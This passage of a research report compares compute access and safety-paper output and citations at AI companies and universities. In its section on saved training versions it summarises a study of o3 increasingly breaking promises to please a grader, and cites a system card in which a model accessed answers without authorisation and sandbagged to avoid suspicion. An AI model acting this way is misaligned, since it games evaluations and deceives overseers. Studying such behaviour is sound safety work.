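The study's summaries of its main result differ. The abstract reports that more computing is correlated with citations and national funding, while the project's web page, *Chasing Compute*, mentions acceptance rates and national funding but not citations. The evidence is weaker for acceptance than for citations. ICLR was the only one of the eight conferences to publish its rejected papers, and although these had used fewer GPUs on average, the distributions for accepted and rejected papers were very similar. The introduction nevertheless refers to higher acceptance rates at eight venues. Hao and colleagues conclude in the discussion that adding GPUs does not inherently lead to higher impact,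 and their data do not contradict this.

It is also unclear whether the speed or the number of GPUs matters more. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* found that citations were more consistently linked to the number of GPUs than to the use of newer chips. Neither study was designed to show why a link exists.

### Universities and companies

Hao and colleagues found no significant difference in GPU count or speed between university and company papers, but an older study did find a gap. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that in papers from NeurIPS 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, teams with an industry author reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. Around 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best academic set-ups, while some of the rest had about the same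 hardware as academics.

Their data had gaps too. From a random sample of 519 papers, they could infer training compute for only 109 models. Some of the other papers probably trained nothing, but many must have given too little detail. (A caption gives the number of papers as 2,333, which is probably the size of the whole conference.)

Both findings can be right, because the fivefold gap is between means and a few projects could account for most of it. If 100 university papers used 4 GPUs each, and 98 of 100 company papers also used 4 while the other two used 800 each, the company mean would be about 20, five times the university mean. Both medians would still be 4, and a rank-based test would show almost no difference. Hao and colleagues themselves describe industry as dominant in the high-TFLOP/s range.

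The studies also classify papers differently. Besiroglu and colleagues counted a paper as industry-affiliated if any of its authors worked at a company, whereas Hao and colleagues used the senior author's first-listed institution. Suppose a doctoral student interns at Google, runs the experiments on Google's chips and publishes with a professor as senior author. If the student or a colleague lists Google as an affiliation, the paper is an industry paper in the older study and a university paper in the newer one.

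A larger sample suggests that the grouping of mixed company and university teams matters. Among 5,357 language processing papers analyzed in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, those with any industry author had 84.8% more hardware capacity, after adjusting for year, conference and topic. The calculation uses logarithms, which keep a few giant clusters from dominating, so a gap smaller than fivefold is expected. A fuller version of the model implies that papers written entirely by company researchers had about three times the capacity of papers with no company author, and mixed teams roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times. These numbers are rough because the categories overlap, but if mixed teams are in the middle, moving them from the company group to the university group raises the university figures.

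| Study | Papers | What counts as industry | Hardware compared with other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | NeurIPS, 2021 | Any industry author | About 5 times as powerful on average |
| *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* | Three language processing conferences, 2020–2025 | Any industry author | About 1.8 times, adjusted |
| Hao and colleagues | Foundation-model papers, 2022–2024 | Senior author's institution | No significant difference |

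Selective disclosure is unlikely to explain the gap, because papers in the language processing sample reported their hardware about as often with an industry author as without one.

If safety papers follow the same pattern, a typical company paper used about as much hardware as a typical university paper, and the difference lies in a few large projects such as Gemma Scope. Universities now train very few large models. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 23 models from 2022 with more than a billion parameters, of which 16 were made by companies alone and one by universities alone. By 2024, companies produced nearly 90% of notable models, according to Allen and Taufer, and Epoch AI found none from academia.

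### What academics can use

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024 about the hardware available to them, rather than the hardware they used in published papers. The researchers recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in Slack channels, so the answers are a rough guide. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some of the better equipped had four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. One in ten had access to H100s, then the newest generation, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

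The median in published papers is also four. Researchers evidently use about as much hardware as they have, so we can't tell from this whether they would have used more if they had it.

Many respondents wanted more compute, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. One reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits were much longer around deadlines. For 41%, the cluster could not run one job across several servers, which limits the size of model they can train. Most used their GPUs to fine-tune models, run them or train small ones, and 57% used them to analyse models, as interpretability researchers do. Only 17% did any pretraining, on models with fewer than a billion parameters.

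Khandelwal and colleagues then measured how long pretraining would take on this kind of hardware. Their main example was Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters that originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. On four A100s, it would take 41 days with default settings and 18 days with the best combination of known speed-ups. A machine with four H100s cost about $130,000 and needed 8 days, while one with two consumer GPUs cost about $4,000 and needed 108 days.

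Training larger models is impractical for most groups. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, about the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, would take 170 days to train on four A100s even with the speed-ups. A safety experiment comparing five such models would take more than two years. On eight H100s, one model takes 32 days and all five take about five months, so a well-equipped group could run the experiment if it had the machine to itself.

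These figures are more than two years old, and newer ones are hard to find. In November 2026 Allen and Taufer still relied on the 2024 survey for data on academics' access to GPUs. Some universities have bought a lot of hardware since. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* listed Harvard, with 384 H100s, and Princeton, with 300, among the best-equipped universities in the world at the time, when Meta planned to buy 350,000. By late 2025 the University of Texas at Austin had more than 5,000 GPUs, over 4,000 of them from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, according to its *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* (2025).

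A university's GPU total is a poor guide to what one student can use. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) counts large, centrally managed clusters shared by researchers in many disciplines. If a thousand people share 5,000 GPUs, each has five on average, which is close to what the 2024 respondents had. Many institutions have nothing comparable. One professor in the survey, at an American liberal arts college, had four consumer GPUs in a desktop computer and no cluster.

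Shared national computers help some of those left out. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. But Allen and Taufer report that the most research-intensive US universities accounted for about 71% of the users of national computing resources and roughly three-quarters of the computing time from 2014 to 2023.

Scarce hardware may not be what limits research. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in universities and companies. More of them named talent than compute as the limit on their choice of projects and as their priority for extra funding. Academics spent less on compute than industry researchers, but the survey team told AIhub that academics did not report using significantly less of it. When respondents had to change their research plans,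 the reason was more often a lack of people or data than a lack of compute.

The two surveys had different questions, so their results can both be right. A doctoral student who waits three days for a GPU will rate the cluster poorly, but may still think a good engineer would speed up the project more than four extra GPUs would.

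## Safety publications from AI companies and universities

Companies could publish more safety research than universities, or research that other people use more, even if a typical company paper uses no more hardware than a typical university paper. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The papers come from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington).

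Their definition of safety includes privacy, bias and policy as well as alignment and interpretability. A keyword search on titles and abstracts removed about half of the papers, and a small OpenAI model then rejected about two-thirds of the rest.

### Whole papers and fractions of papers

Universities have 795 of the safety papers and companies have 383. These are whole counts, which give an institution the same credit whether it supplied one author or all of them. For most of their analysis, Strauss and colleagues instead use fractional counting, which divides each paper and its citations among the authors' institutions.

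Suppose a paper with 200 citations has four authors, two at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at the University of Toronto. OpenAI is credited with half a paper and 100 citations, and Stanford with a quarter of a paper and 50 citations. The last quarter goes uncredited because Toronto is not in the study. All authors have equal weight, so a student who ran every experiment counts as much as a colleague who commented on a draft.

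Counted this way, universities have 438 safety papers and companies have 255. The ratio of university to company papers falls from 2.1 to 1.7 because university papers had more authors from institutions outside the study.

Safety makes up a larger share of company output, at about 17% of papers compared with 12% for universities. (Strauss and colleagues also list 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers as "all generative AI". Those numbers add up to 9,439 only if they leave out the safety papers.)

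### Citations for all generative AI and for safety

The study's main citation totals cover all generative AI papers, most of which are not about safety. Universities have 3,578 papers with 78,858 citations, or about 22 per paper, and companies have 1,527 papers with 119,845 citations, or about 78 per paper.

| Institution | Papers (fractional) | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
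| Google DeepMind (including the rest of Google) | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 13,010 | 30 |
| MIT | 607 | 12,276 | 20 |
| UC Berkeley | 421 | 9,705 | 23 |
| New York University | 411 | 7,136 | 17 |

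Citations per paper vary widely among the companies. Microsoft's papers average 32 citations, barely more than the University of Washington's 30. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic together published an eighth of the company papers but received almost a third of the company citations. These averages are not adjusted for the papers' age.

Strauss and colleagues show citations of safety papers alone, by institution, in a bar chart that labels the larger topics within each bar but gives no totals. Anthropic has the most citations, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each has far more than any university on the chart. The University of Washington has the most among the universities, ahead of Carnegie Mellon and Stanford.

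Anthropic's safety papers have roughly 6,000 citations, judging by the bar in the chart, and can't have more than 8,127, the total for everything Anthropic published. Safety work therefore received at least 70% of Anthropic's citations. OpenAI's safety papers have fewer citations than Anthropic's, so they account for less than half of OpenAI's 17,709 citations. Google's safety papers account for less than 12% of its citations.

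Anthropic did this with only 62 papers on all subjects, fewer than the 73 safety papers of the average university in the study. Alignment research and testing account for most of the companies' lead, while universities get far more of their citations from research on ethics and bias. The result fits the classification of 521 safety papers, in which frontier labs contributed to about half of the highly cited work.

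Companies may simply work on topics that attract more citations. To check this, Strauss and colleagues ran a logistic regression on whether a paper was among the 1% most cited:

logit Pr(top 1%) = β₀ + β(topic) + γ(company or university) + δ(topic × company or university)

The last term lets the company advantage differ between topics. After they accounted for topic, the chance of reaching the top 1% rose from below 1–2% for university papers to as much as 9% for company papers. They describe this as a 4.5-fold increase in the odds. (Going from 2% to 9% multiplies the probability by 4.5 and the odds by 4.8.)

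A model with this last term mainly compares companies and universities within each topic, and the numbers within a topic are small. The 383 company safety papers cover eight topics, an average of about 48 papers each, so 9% of a topic is about four papers. One paper more or fewer would change that percentage by about two points. The regression also has no term for the year of publication, the authors' fame or the model they used. The higher chance for companies is probably real, but it could have many causes other than access to better models.

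### One missing paper

Strauss and colleagues say their data seem to omit the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues, which had about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. The dataset has an earlier version of the work, but without a citation count.

Adding those citations would raise OpenAI's total for all generative AI from 17,709 to about 30,700, and its average from 278 per paper to about 480. The safety chart would change even more, with OpenAI moving well ahead of Anthropic into first place. This one paper would add 44% to the roughly 29,500 citations that the labelled parts of the chart show for all eleven institutions.

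The regression has the same problem, because Strauss and colleagues replaced missing values with zeros. If they included the earlier version of InstructGPT, it counted as a company paper with zero citations.

This error and the decision not to collect papers from Meta's website both make the companies' lead look smaller than it was. The finding that company papers get more citations is therefore more reliable than any figure for how many more. But citation totals are a loose measure of influence on safety. Many papers probably cite InstructGPT because human feedback makes an assistant more useful.

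Strauss and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in *IEEE Access* in 2026. It covers the same 1,178 papers and has the same end date, so it includes no research from the 20 months before December 2026.

### What the companies had published by 2024

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, used a much narrower definition. They looked for technical research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. A paper qualified if Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI had published it on the company's website, or if the first author worked at one of them. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024. (An error in their code had left some papers out of the first version, which they corrected that September.)

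| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

The companies did not concentrate on research that only they could do. Almost a quarter of their papers were on interpretability, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that universities are well suited to this work because developing better techniques does not require the largest models.

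None of the 80 papers was about controlling untrusted AIs, although researchers in universities and civil society had begun to explore the subject. In the classification of 521 papers, control and monitoring later had the largest share of results that needed a frontier model. So up to mid-2024, the companies with the best models were publishing almost nothing in an area where those models may matter most. The first-author rule may exclude some of their work, since it leaves out papers on which company staff only assisted, unless the company also posted them.

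Delaney and colleagues also named three neglected topics that they did not expect companies to gain much more reason to pursue: multi-agent safety, safety by design, and model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a harmful trait to study it. OpenAI staff later co-wrote a paper that relies on model organisms, so the forecast was too pessimistic about them in at least one case.

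A later count, *how much of ai labs research is safety*, runs to 2025. It lists 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. These numbers are a poor measure of which company does the most research, because one blog post may summarise several papers and another may report a weekend's experiment. The count used a language model to sort the publications by title alone, which could misclassify work such as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, whose title would suit a safety paper or a product paper equally well.

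### Versions saved during training

Counts like these give equal weight to a paper that any competent group could have written and one that required a company's cooperation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example of the second kind. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models for deception and related dangers.

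These publications are about reward-seeking. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and the model may learn to do what it predicts the grader will reward instead of what its developers want. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that has learned to do what they want, so ordinary testing can't tell them apart.

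Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor, and measured

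gap = (rate of broken promises when the grader rewards completion) − (rate when the grader rewards honesty)

A model that ignores the grader and follows the leadership would have a negative gap. The larger the positive gap, the more the model follows the grader.

They applied this to two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 percentage points. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. Across 14 coding evaluations that used harmless style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, the model's tendency to follow what it believed the grader preferred also tended to grow during training. The strength of this trend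 varied between evaluations, and all of these results come from one training run.

No outside group, whatever its budget, could have made this comparison without OpenAI's help. OpenAI sells access to the finished o3 but does not offer the saved versions or a version without safety training.

Recording the model's size or rank would not reveal this advantage. The early and late versions of o3 have the same number of parameters and differ only in how much training they received. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so it was well behind the frontier when the paper appeared in July 2026.

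The classification of 521 papers would put the paper by Højmark and colleagues in the mixed-access category, because they also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The share of papers that needed internal access is therefore at least the 1.8% listed as relying on internal access alone.

Outsiders could repeat the part of the study on gpt-oss-120b. The model's average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points, and it rose to 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests. Each fine-tuned copy saw about 20 million tokens. The model uses about 5 billion parameters per token, and the researchers used LoRA, which needs roughly four operations per parameter instead of six. One copy therefore took

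4 × (5.1 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁷) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That is about as much as the single insecure-code run in *Emergent Misalignment*. A university could also run its own reinforcement learning on an open-weight model and test whether reward-seeking increases. But it could not find out whether reward-seeking had increased during a commercial model's training, which is what a regulator or customer would want to know.

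### Data from deployed products

Companies also publish little about how their products behave in use, although they have the conversations and failure reports needed to study it. In a keyword search for areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, Strauss and colleagues found 67 company papers (4% of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6% of the universities' output).

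These percentages are shares of all generative AI papers. The AI Disclosures Project's summary of the study, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), wrongly applies the 4% to companies' safety research and says the other 96% deals only with concerns that arise before release. Strauss and colleagues report what share of the papers in each area they classed as safety research, from 18% in finance to 94% in copyright. Applying those shares to the company papers puts about 32 of the 255 company safety papers, or roughly 12%, in these areas. That is still a small share for organisations with exclusive access to the data, though a keyword search will miss some relevant work.

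### Work missing from the record

Companies have several reasons not to publish safety research. Delaney and colleagues point out that some methods make a model both safer and more capable, so publishing them would help competitors. Details of a safeguard can help people who want to defeat it, and some results could have implications for national security. Researchers may also not want to spend time writing a paper.

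Companies have more reason to withhold safety research on some topics than on others. Interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, but research on resisting attacks may show attackers what to try next. Interpretability therefore probably makes up a larger share of companies' published safety work than of all their safety work, and robustness a smaller share. Academics, by contrast, have strong reason to publish what they finish because their careers depend on publications. The count of 795 university papers and 383 company papers is thus a poor guide to how much safety research each group did.

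Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They mention the company's growing focus on its Gemini products and reporting that it may be holding back papers for competitive reasons. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no comparable products to protect. Some of the decline probably has another cause, such as delays in adding new papers to the database.

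The choice of database can leave an entire company out of a study. Strauss and colleagues took most of the papers they studied from OpenAlex, a free index of research. OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic, the institution with the most safety citations, so they collected Anthropic's work from its website.

Even their larger collection leaves out system cards, the reports companies publish on how they tested a new model. Some of these contain results that no outsider could have obtained. Højmark and colleagues cite one on Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Leaving out system cards makes sense for a count of papers, since much of their content is routine testing, but it means that findings like this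 one are not counted in Anthropic's output or citations.

### Joint papers and changes of employer

Dividing papers between companies and universities becomes harder when their researchers work together. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little joint authorship between their two groups. In the survey of three machine learning conferences, however, Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 safety papers but led only 42, so the company's output depends greatly on the rule for assigning credit. Many of the company's partners are also outside the group that Strauss and colleagues studied. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, led 46 papers in the conference survey, more than Google DeepMind, but is not one of the six universities in their study.

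Fractional counting divides the credit for a joint paper, but it doesn't measure what each side contributed. If two of the eight people who wrote the reward-seeking paper work at OpenAI, the company gets credit for a quarter of the paper, even though only OpenAI could provide the saved versions of o3 that were tested. A company could get just as large a share of another paper because an employee occasionally advised a student who worked entirely with open-weight models.

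Researchers also change employers. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) cites figures from Stanford's AI Index on where new AI PhD graduates go to work. In 2011, about 41% went into industry and 42% into academia. By 2022, the shares were 71% and 20%. If a paper comes out after a graduate joins a company, the company can receive the credit for a method the graduate developed as a student.

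The rule for people with two employers can also favour companies. Strauss and colleagues credit each author to one institution, choosing one from their list of eleven where they can. An Oxford professor who spends one day a week at Google counts entirely as a Google author, because Oxford is not on the list.

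## Whether citations follow access to larger models

Frontier labs have better models than universities and their papers collect more citations, but the better models may not be the reason. Three results so far are consistent with better models leading to more citations. Highly cited papers scored higher for capability dependence in *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*. Citations rose with total hardware speed in the data of Hao and colleagues. Company papers averaged 78 citations, against 22 for university papers, in the study by Strauss and colleagues. None of the three studies measured model size.

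### Model size and citations across the sciences

In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured whether citations follow access to larger models across science as a whole. They linked 1,629 foundation models released by 2024 to 522,248 papers that cite them. Many papers cite a model only in passing, so the team used GPT-4.1-mini to read the sentences around each citation and classify it as use, retraining or mere mention. They counted only use and retraining as adoption.

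Among papers since 2020, a model with ten times as many parameters goes with about 1.2 times as many citations, after adjusting for the year of publication and the scientific field. For two models with N₁ and N₂ parameters, the expected ratio of citations is therefore

1.2^(log₁₀(N₂/N₁))

Going from 7 billion to 700 billion parameters takes two tenfold increases, and a factor of 1.2 for each gives 1.2² = 1.44. If papers that used the smaller model averaged 10 citations, papers that used the larger one would average about 14.

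That example is an extreme case in the data. Nearly three-quarters of the models that scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, and Trišović and colleagues estimate that scientists had adopted models above 100 billion parameters fewer than 10,000 times in total by then. The 1.2 comes mostly from comparisons between much smaller models. Two of the most popular are ResNet-152, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, and BERT-Large, a language model with about 340 million. If papers on text get more citations than papers on images, larger models will appear to increase citations even if size has no effect. Adjusting for field does not solve this, because both kinds of paper count as computer science.

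The regression explains 13.6% of the variation in citations (r² = 0.136). If that figure includes the contributions of year and field, as it normally would, model size accounts for only part of it. The typical error in predicting a paper's citations is 7% smaller than it would be without any of these variables, since √(1 − 0.136) = 0.93.

A 44% difference is small compared with how much citations vary between papers. Among the foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues collected, the median was 8 citations and the mean 40. If the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve, that gap between the median and the mean implies that one standard deviation is a factor of six. With that much spread, if two papers came from the same year and field, and one used a 7-billion-parameter model and the other a 700-billion-parameter model, the paper with the larger model would have more citations about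 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Papers that used larger models also appeared in more prominent journals. The journal's impact factor, roughly the average number of citations to its recent articles, was 0.9 higher for a tenfold increase in parameters. Some of the extra citations may come from these journals' larger readership.

Trišović and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. They report the regression in a few sentences and a chart, without a table of coefficients, and plan to release the data and code only after publishing further studies based on them. For now, outsiders can't check whether the link holds after adjusting for the model's type or age.

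The sample is also not drawn from safety research. Vision models account for 62% of all use, and more than half of adoptions in chemistry are of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Safety researchers often study the model itself rather than using it as a tool, as chemists do. Their readers may care much more about how the newest model behaves than about which image classifier a hospital used, so the link could be steeper in safety research. It could also be weaker, since much of interpretability and theory gains little from a larger model.

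### Industry and fame in safety benchmarks

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 safety benchmark papers from the two years after ChatGPT's release. The papers covered prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads), jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and hallucination (plausible but false statements). The study used 382 other papers on the same problems as controls.

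There was no significant difference in citations between benchmarks as a group and the controls, which were other safety papers. To find out which benchmarks get more citations, Chu and colleagues compared the 31 with each other by citations per day since release, excluding self-citations.

Industry involvement made no significant difference to citation rates (p = 0.834). If it truly had no effect, a difference at least as large as the observed one would still appear 83% of the time. The fame of the most prominent author mattered much more. Chu and colleagues measured fame with the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. A researcher whose five papers have 50, 20, 8, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4. The highest h-index on a paper's author list had a rank correlation of 0.71 with its citation rate, where 1 would mean that both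 measures put the papers in exactly the same order. With 31 papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.85, so the strength of the link is uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The result for industry is much weaker evidence, because a test on 31 papers can easily miss a real effect. Suppose 15 of the papers had an industry author and 16 did not, and citations varied as widely as in the data of Hao and colleagues. If industry involvement doubled a paper's citations, the test would miss the effect about four times in five. Citations would have to differ about sixfold for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would be weaker if the split were less even, but stronger if citations varied less within these three topics.

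Chu and colleagues report good statistical power, but for comparisons between the 31 benchmarks and the 382 controls. They also point out that the 31 are every qualifying benchmark from the period, not a sample. That helps in describing what happened to those papers, but 31 cases are still few for judging whether industry involvement would raise the next benchmark's citations.

The "industry" category is also an imprecise measure of access to large models. An author at a small security company counts the same as one at OpenAI, and university groups can test most commercial models through an API. The study has no variable for the size or number of models that each benchmark's creators tested.

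Chu and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the correlation with the h-index reflects fame and how much reflects prominent researchers doing better work. The correlation is not circular, though, because a single successful benchmark can raise its author's h-index by at most one.

### Hardware and citation rank

The best-controlled estimate comes from language processing. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* ranks each paper by citations against others from the same year and on the same topic, and adjusts for the conference and the numbers of authors and organisations. Papers reporting ten times the hardware speed rank 3.5 percentile points higher on average (95% interval 1.3 to 5.8). Adding hardware to the regression raised the share of variation it explains by only 0.4 percentage points.

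The size of the link depends on how one measures citations. In a broader ranking from the research index OpenAlex, the rise was only 1.3 points and could be zero. Using the logarithm of citations, which reflects the typical paper, a tenfold increase in hardware went with 19% more citations, close to the 1.2 times that Trišović and colleagues found for parameters. Using the average number of citations, the increase was 61%. This figure is probably higher because a few hugely cited papers strongly affect the average, and some of them used a lot of hardware.

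Most papers with a lot of hardware were not highly cited. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most hardware had 84 to 90% of the total reported hardware speed but only 27 to 32% of the citations. About 14.5% of them were among the most cited 10% of papers from their year and conference, compared with 9.1% of other papers.

These links are far too weak to account for the companies' lead, most of which probably has other causes. Company papers in the study by Strauss and colleagues averaged 3.5 times as many citations as university papers. If citations rise 1.2 times per tenfold increase in parameters, the companies' models would have to be several million times larger to produce that gap. Language processing papers with an industry author had about 85% more hardware speed than the rest, but even at the steeper rate of 61% per tenfold increase, that difference predicts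 only 14% more citations. These estimates use rates from other fields, and access to the very best model could matter more than a smooth trend suggests.

### Rival explanations

At least six other things could produce a link between large models and citations. The table shows which studies adjust for each one.

| Study | Author fame | Publicity | Topic | Team size | Early access | Number of models tested |
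|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hao and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Strauss and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Trišović and colleagues | No | No | Broad field only | No | No | No |
| Chu and colleagues, industry test | No | No | Three related topics | No | No | No |
| *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |

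Well-known researchers attract readers and may also find it easier to get hardware or a partnership with a lab, so fame could explain some of the link between hardware and citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* tests this by controlling for the authors' citation record before publication, the team's experience and how often other researchers cite their institutions. In the 2,077 papers with complete data, the link with hardware fell from 3.13 percentile points to 2.74, or by about an eighth, so fame explains little of it. Fame may still have a large effect on citations, because it would not produce a link with hardware if famous and unknown researchers used similar amounts. It could explain much more of any link between citations and access to unreleased frontier models, since famous researchers may have more of that access.

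Publicity is harder to measure. A lab can announce a paper on its blog and social media the day it comes out. When Chu and colleagues asked 42 safety researchers what else affects a benchmark's visibility, four mentioned blog posts from major labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Adjusting for how often other researchers cite an institution accounts for some of its prominence, but not for whether it promoted a particular paper. A study could compare papers from the same lab with and without a blog post, though labs presumably promote the papers they expect to do well.

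Evaluation papers depend more on capable models than theory papers do. If they also collect more citations, papers that use capable models will be cited more overall, even if the choice of model makes no difference within either topic. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' lead persisted after they accounted for topic, which suggests that topic is not the whole explanation. However, even the 29 topics in the language processing study are broad. "LLM agents", for example, could cover both a widely used test of coding agents and a little-read study of scheduling software.

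Larger teams can run larger experiments, and they have more colleagues who will hear about the paper and cite it. In a regression with team size, fame and six other factors, Chu and colleagues found no link between the number of authors and citations. But the regression had fewer than four papers per factor, when a common rule of thumb is ten, and it left out industry involvement. Chu and colleagues treat the results as exploratory.

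Early access to a model could earn a paper citations by letting it be the first on its subject. OpenAI's researchers ran the experiments in *Deliberative Alignment* on o1 before the company released the model. An outside group with the same idea would have had to wait for the release, and its paper would have come second. Being first brings citations even if the new model is only slightly more capable than the old one. Trišović and colleagues have the release date of each model and the publication date of each paper, so they could test this by adding the model's age at publication to their regression.

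Any link between citations and large models may come from the number of models each paper tests. Suppose one in five models that researchers choose has more than 100 billion parameters. A paper that tests one model has a 20% chance of including one that large, while a paper that tests ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If readers prefer papers that test many models, papers with large models will tend to be cited more even if nobody cares about size. This would fit the finding in *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* that highly cited papers more often used both open and closed models. That comparison covers only the kinds of model, but the dataset also lists the models each paper used, so counting them would be a better test.

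Adjusting for everything in the table could give the wrong answer, because access could raise citations through some of these factors. A group with access to more models can test more of them, and a lab's early access is part of what makes working there useful. A study of whether capable models lead to more influential research should adjust for timing and the number of models. Adjusting for them in a study of whether working at a frontier lab leads to more influential research would hide part of the effect.

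Citations may also lead to access to larger models, because researchers whose papers are widely cited win grants, buy hardware and get job offers from labs.

### Dividing citations by age

Two of the safety studies divide each paper's citations by its age. This works when the number of citing papers is steady, but safety research has grown very fast. Chu and colleagues counted nearly 50,000 papers on the safety of language models in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

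Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers in 2023 and doubles its output each year, to 8,000 in 2026. Two papers are equally good, and each is cited by 1% of the papers published in any year after its release. Paper A came out at the start of 2023 and paper B at the start of 2026.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total | Per paper-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 150 | 37.5 |
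| Paper B | – | – | – | 80 | 80 | 80 |

At the end of 2026, paper B's citation rate is more than twice paper A's. Only paper B would exceed the cutoff of 45.8 that *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* uses for highly cited papers.

Delay has the opposite effect, because researchers need time to read a paper and finish their own. Suppose that nobody cites a paper in its first six months. Paper B then has 40 citations after one year, a rate of 40 per year, while paper A's rate barely changes, at about 36. At eight months old, paper B would have had a rate of only 20. The same paper can therefore look much less important if its citations are counted early. The newest papers in the classification were about eight months old when its author collected the citations, and more than half of the scored papers date from 2025.

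If the citation measure favours older or newer papers, it could distort the comparison between capability dependence and citations, because a larger share of papers needed a frontier model in 2023 than in 2025. A bias towards older papers would make frontier-dependent work look more influential than it is, and a bias towards newer papers would make it look less influential. Without citation rates for each year, one can't tell which effect is stronger.

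Counting only the citations in each paper's first year does not help either. Without the delay, paper A would have 10 and paper B 80, because the field was eight times larger when paper B came out. Ranking papers against others from the same year, as the language processing study does, deals with both problems, because those papers had the same potential readers and the same time to reach them. That study also leaves papers published after 2023 out of its citation analysis so that the rest have had a few years to collect citations.

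Ranking needs enough papers to compare, however. The classification has citation counts for 409 papers over seven years, and splitting them by year and subfield would leave only a few papers in many groups. A year may also be too long a window for the fastest-growing subfields, since a paper from January has had eleven more months to collect citations than one from December. Comparing papers from the same quarter would be fairer but would need an even larger sample.

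### Designs that could test for cause

All six studies in the table of rival explanations are observational. A better design would compare cases where access to larger models differs but other factors stay the same.

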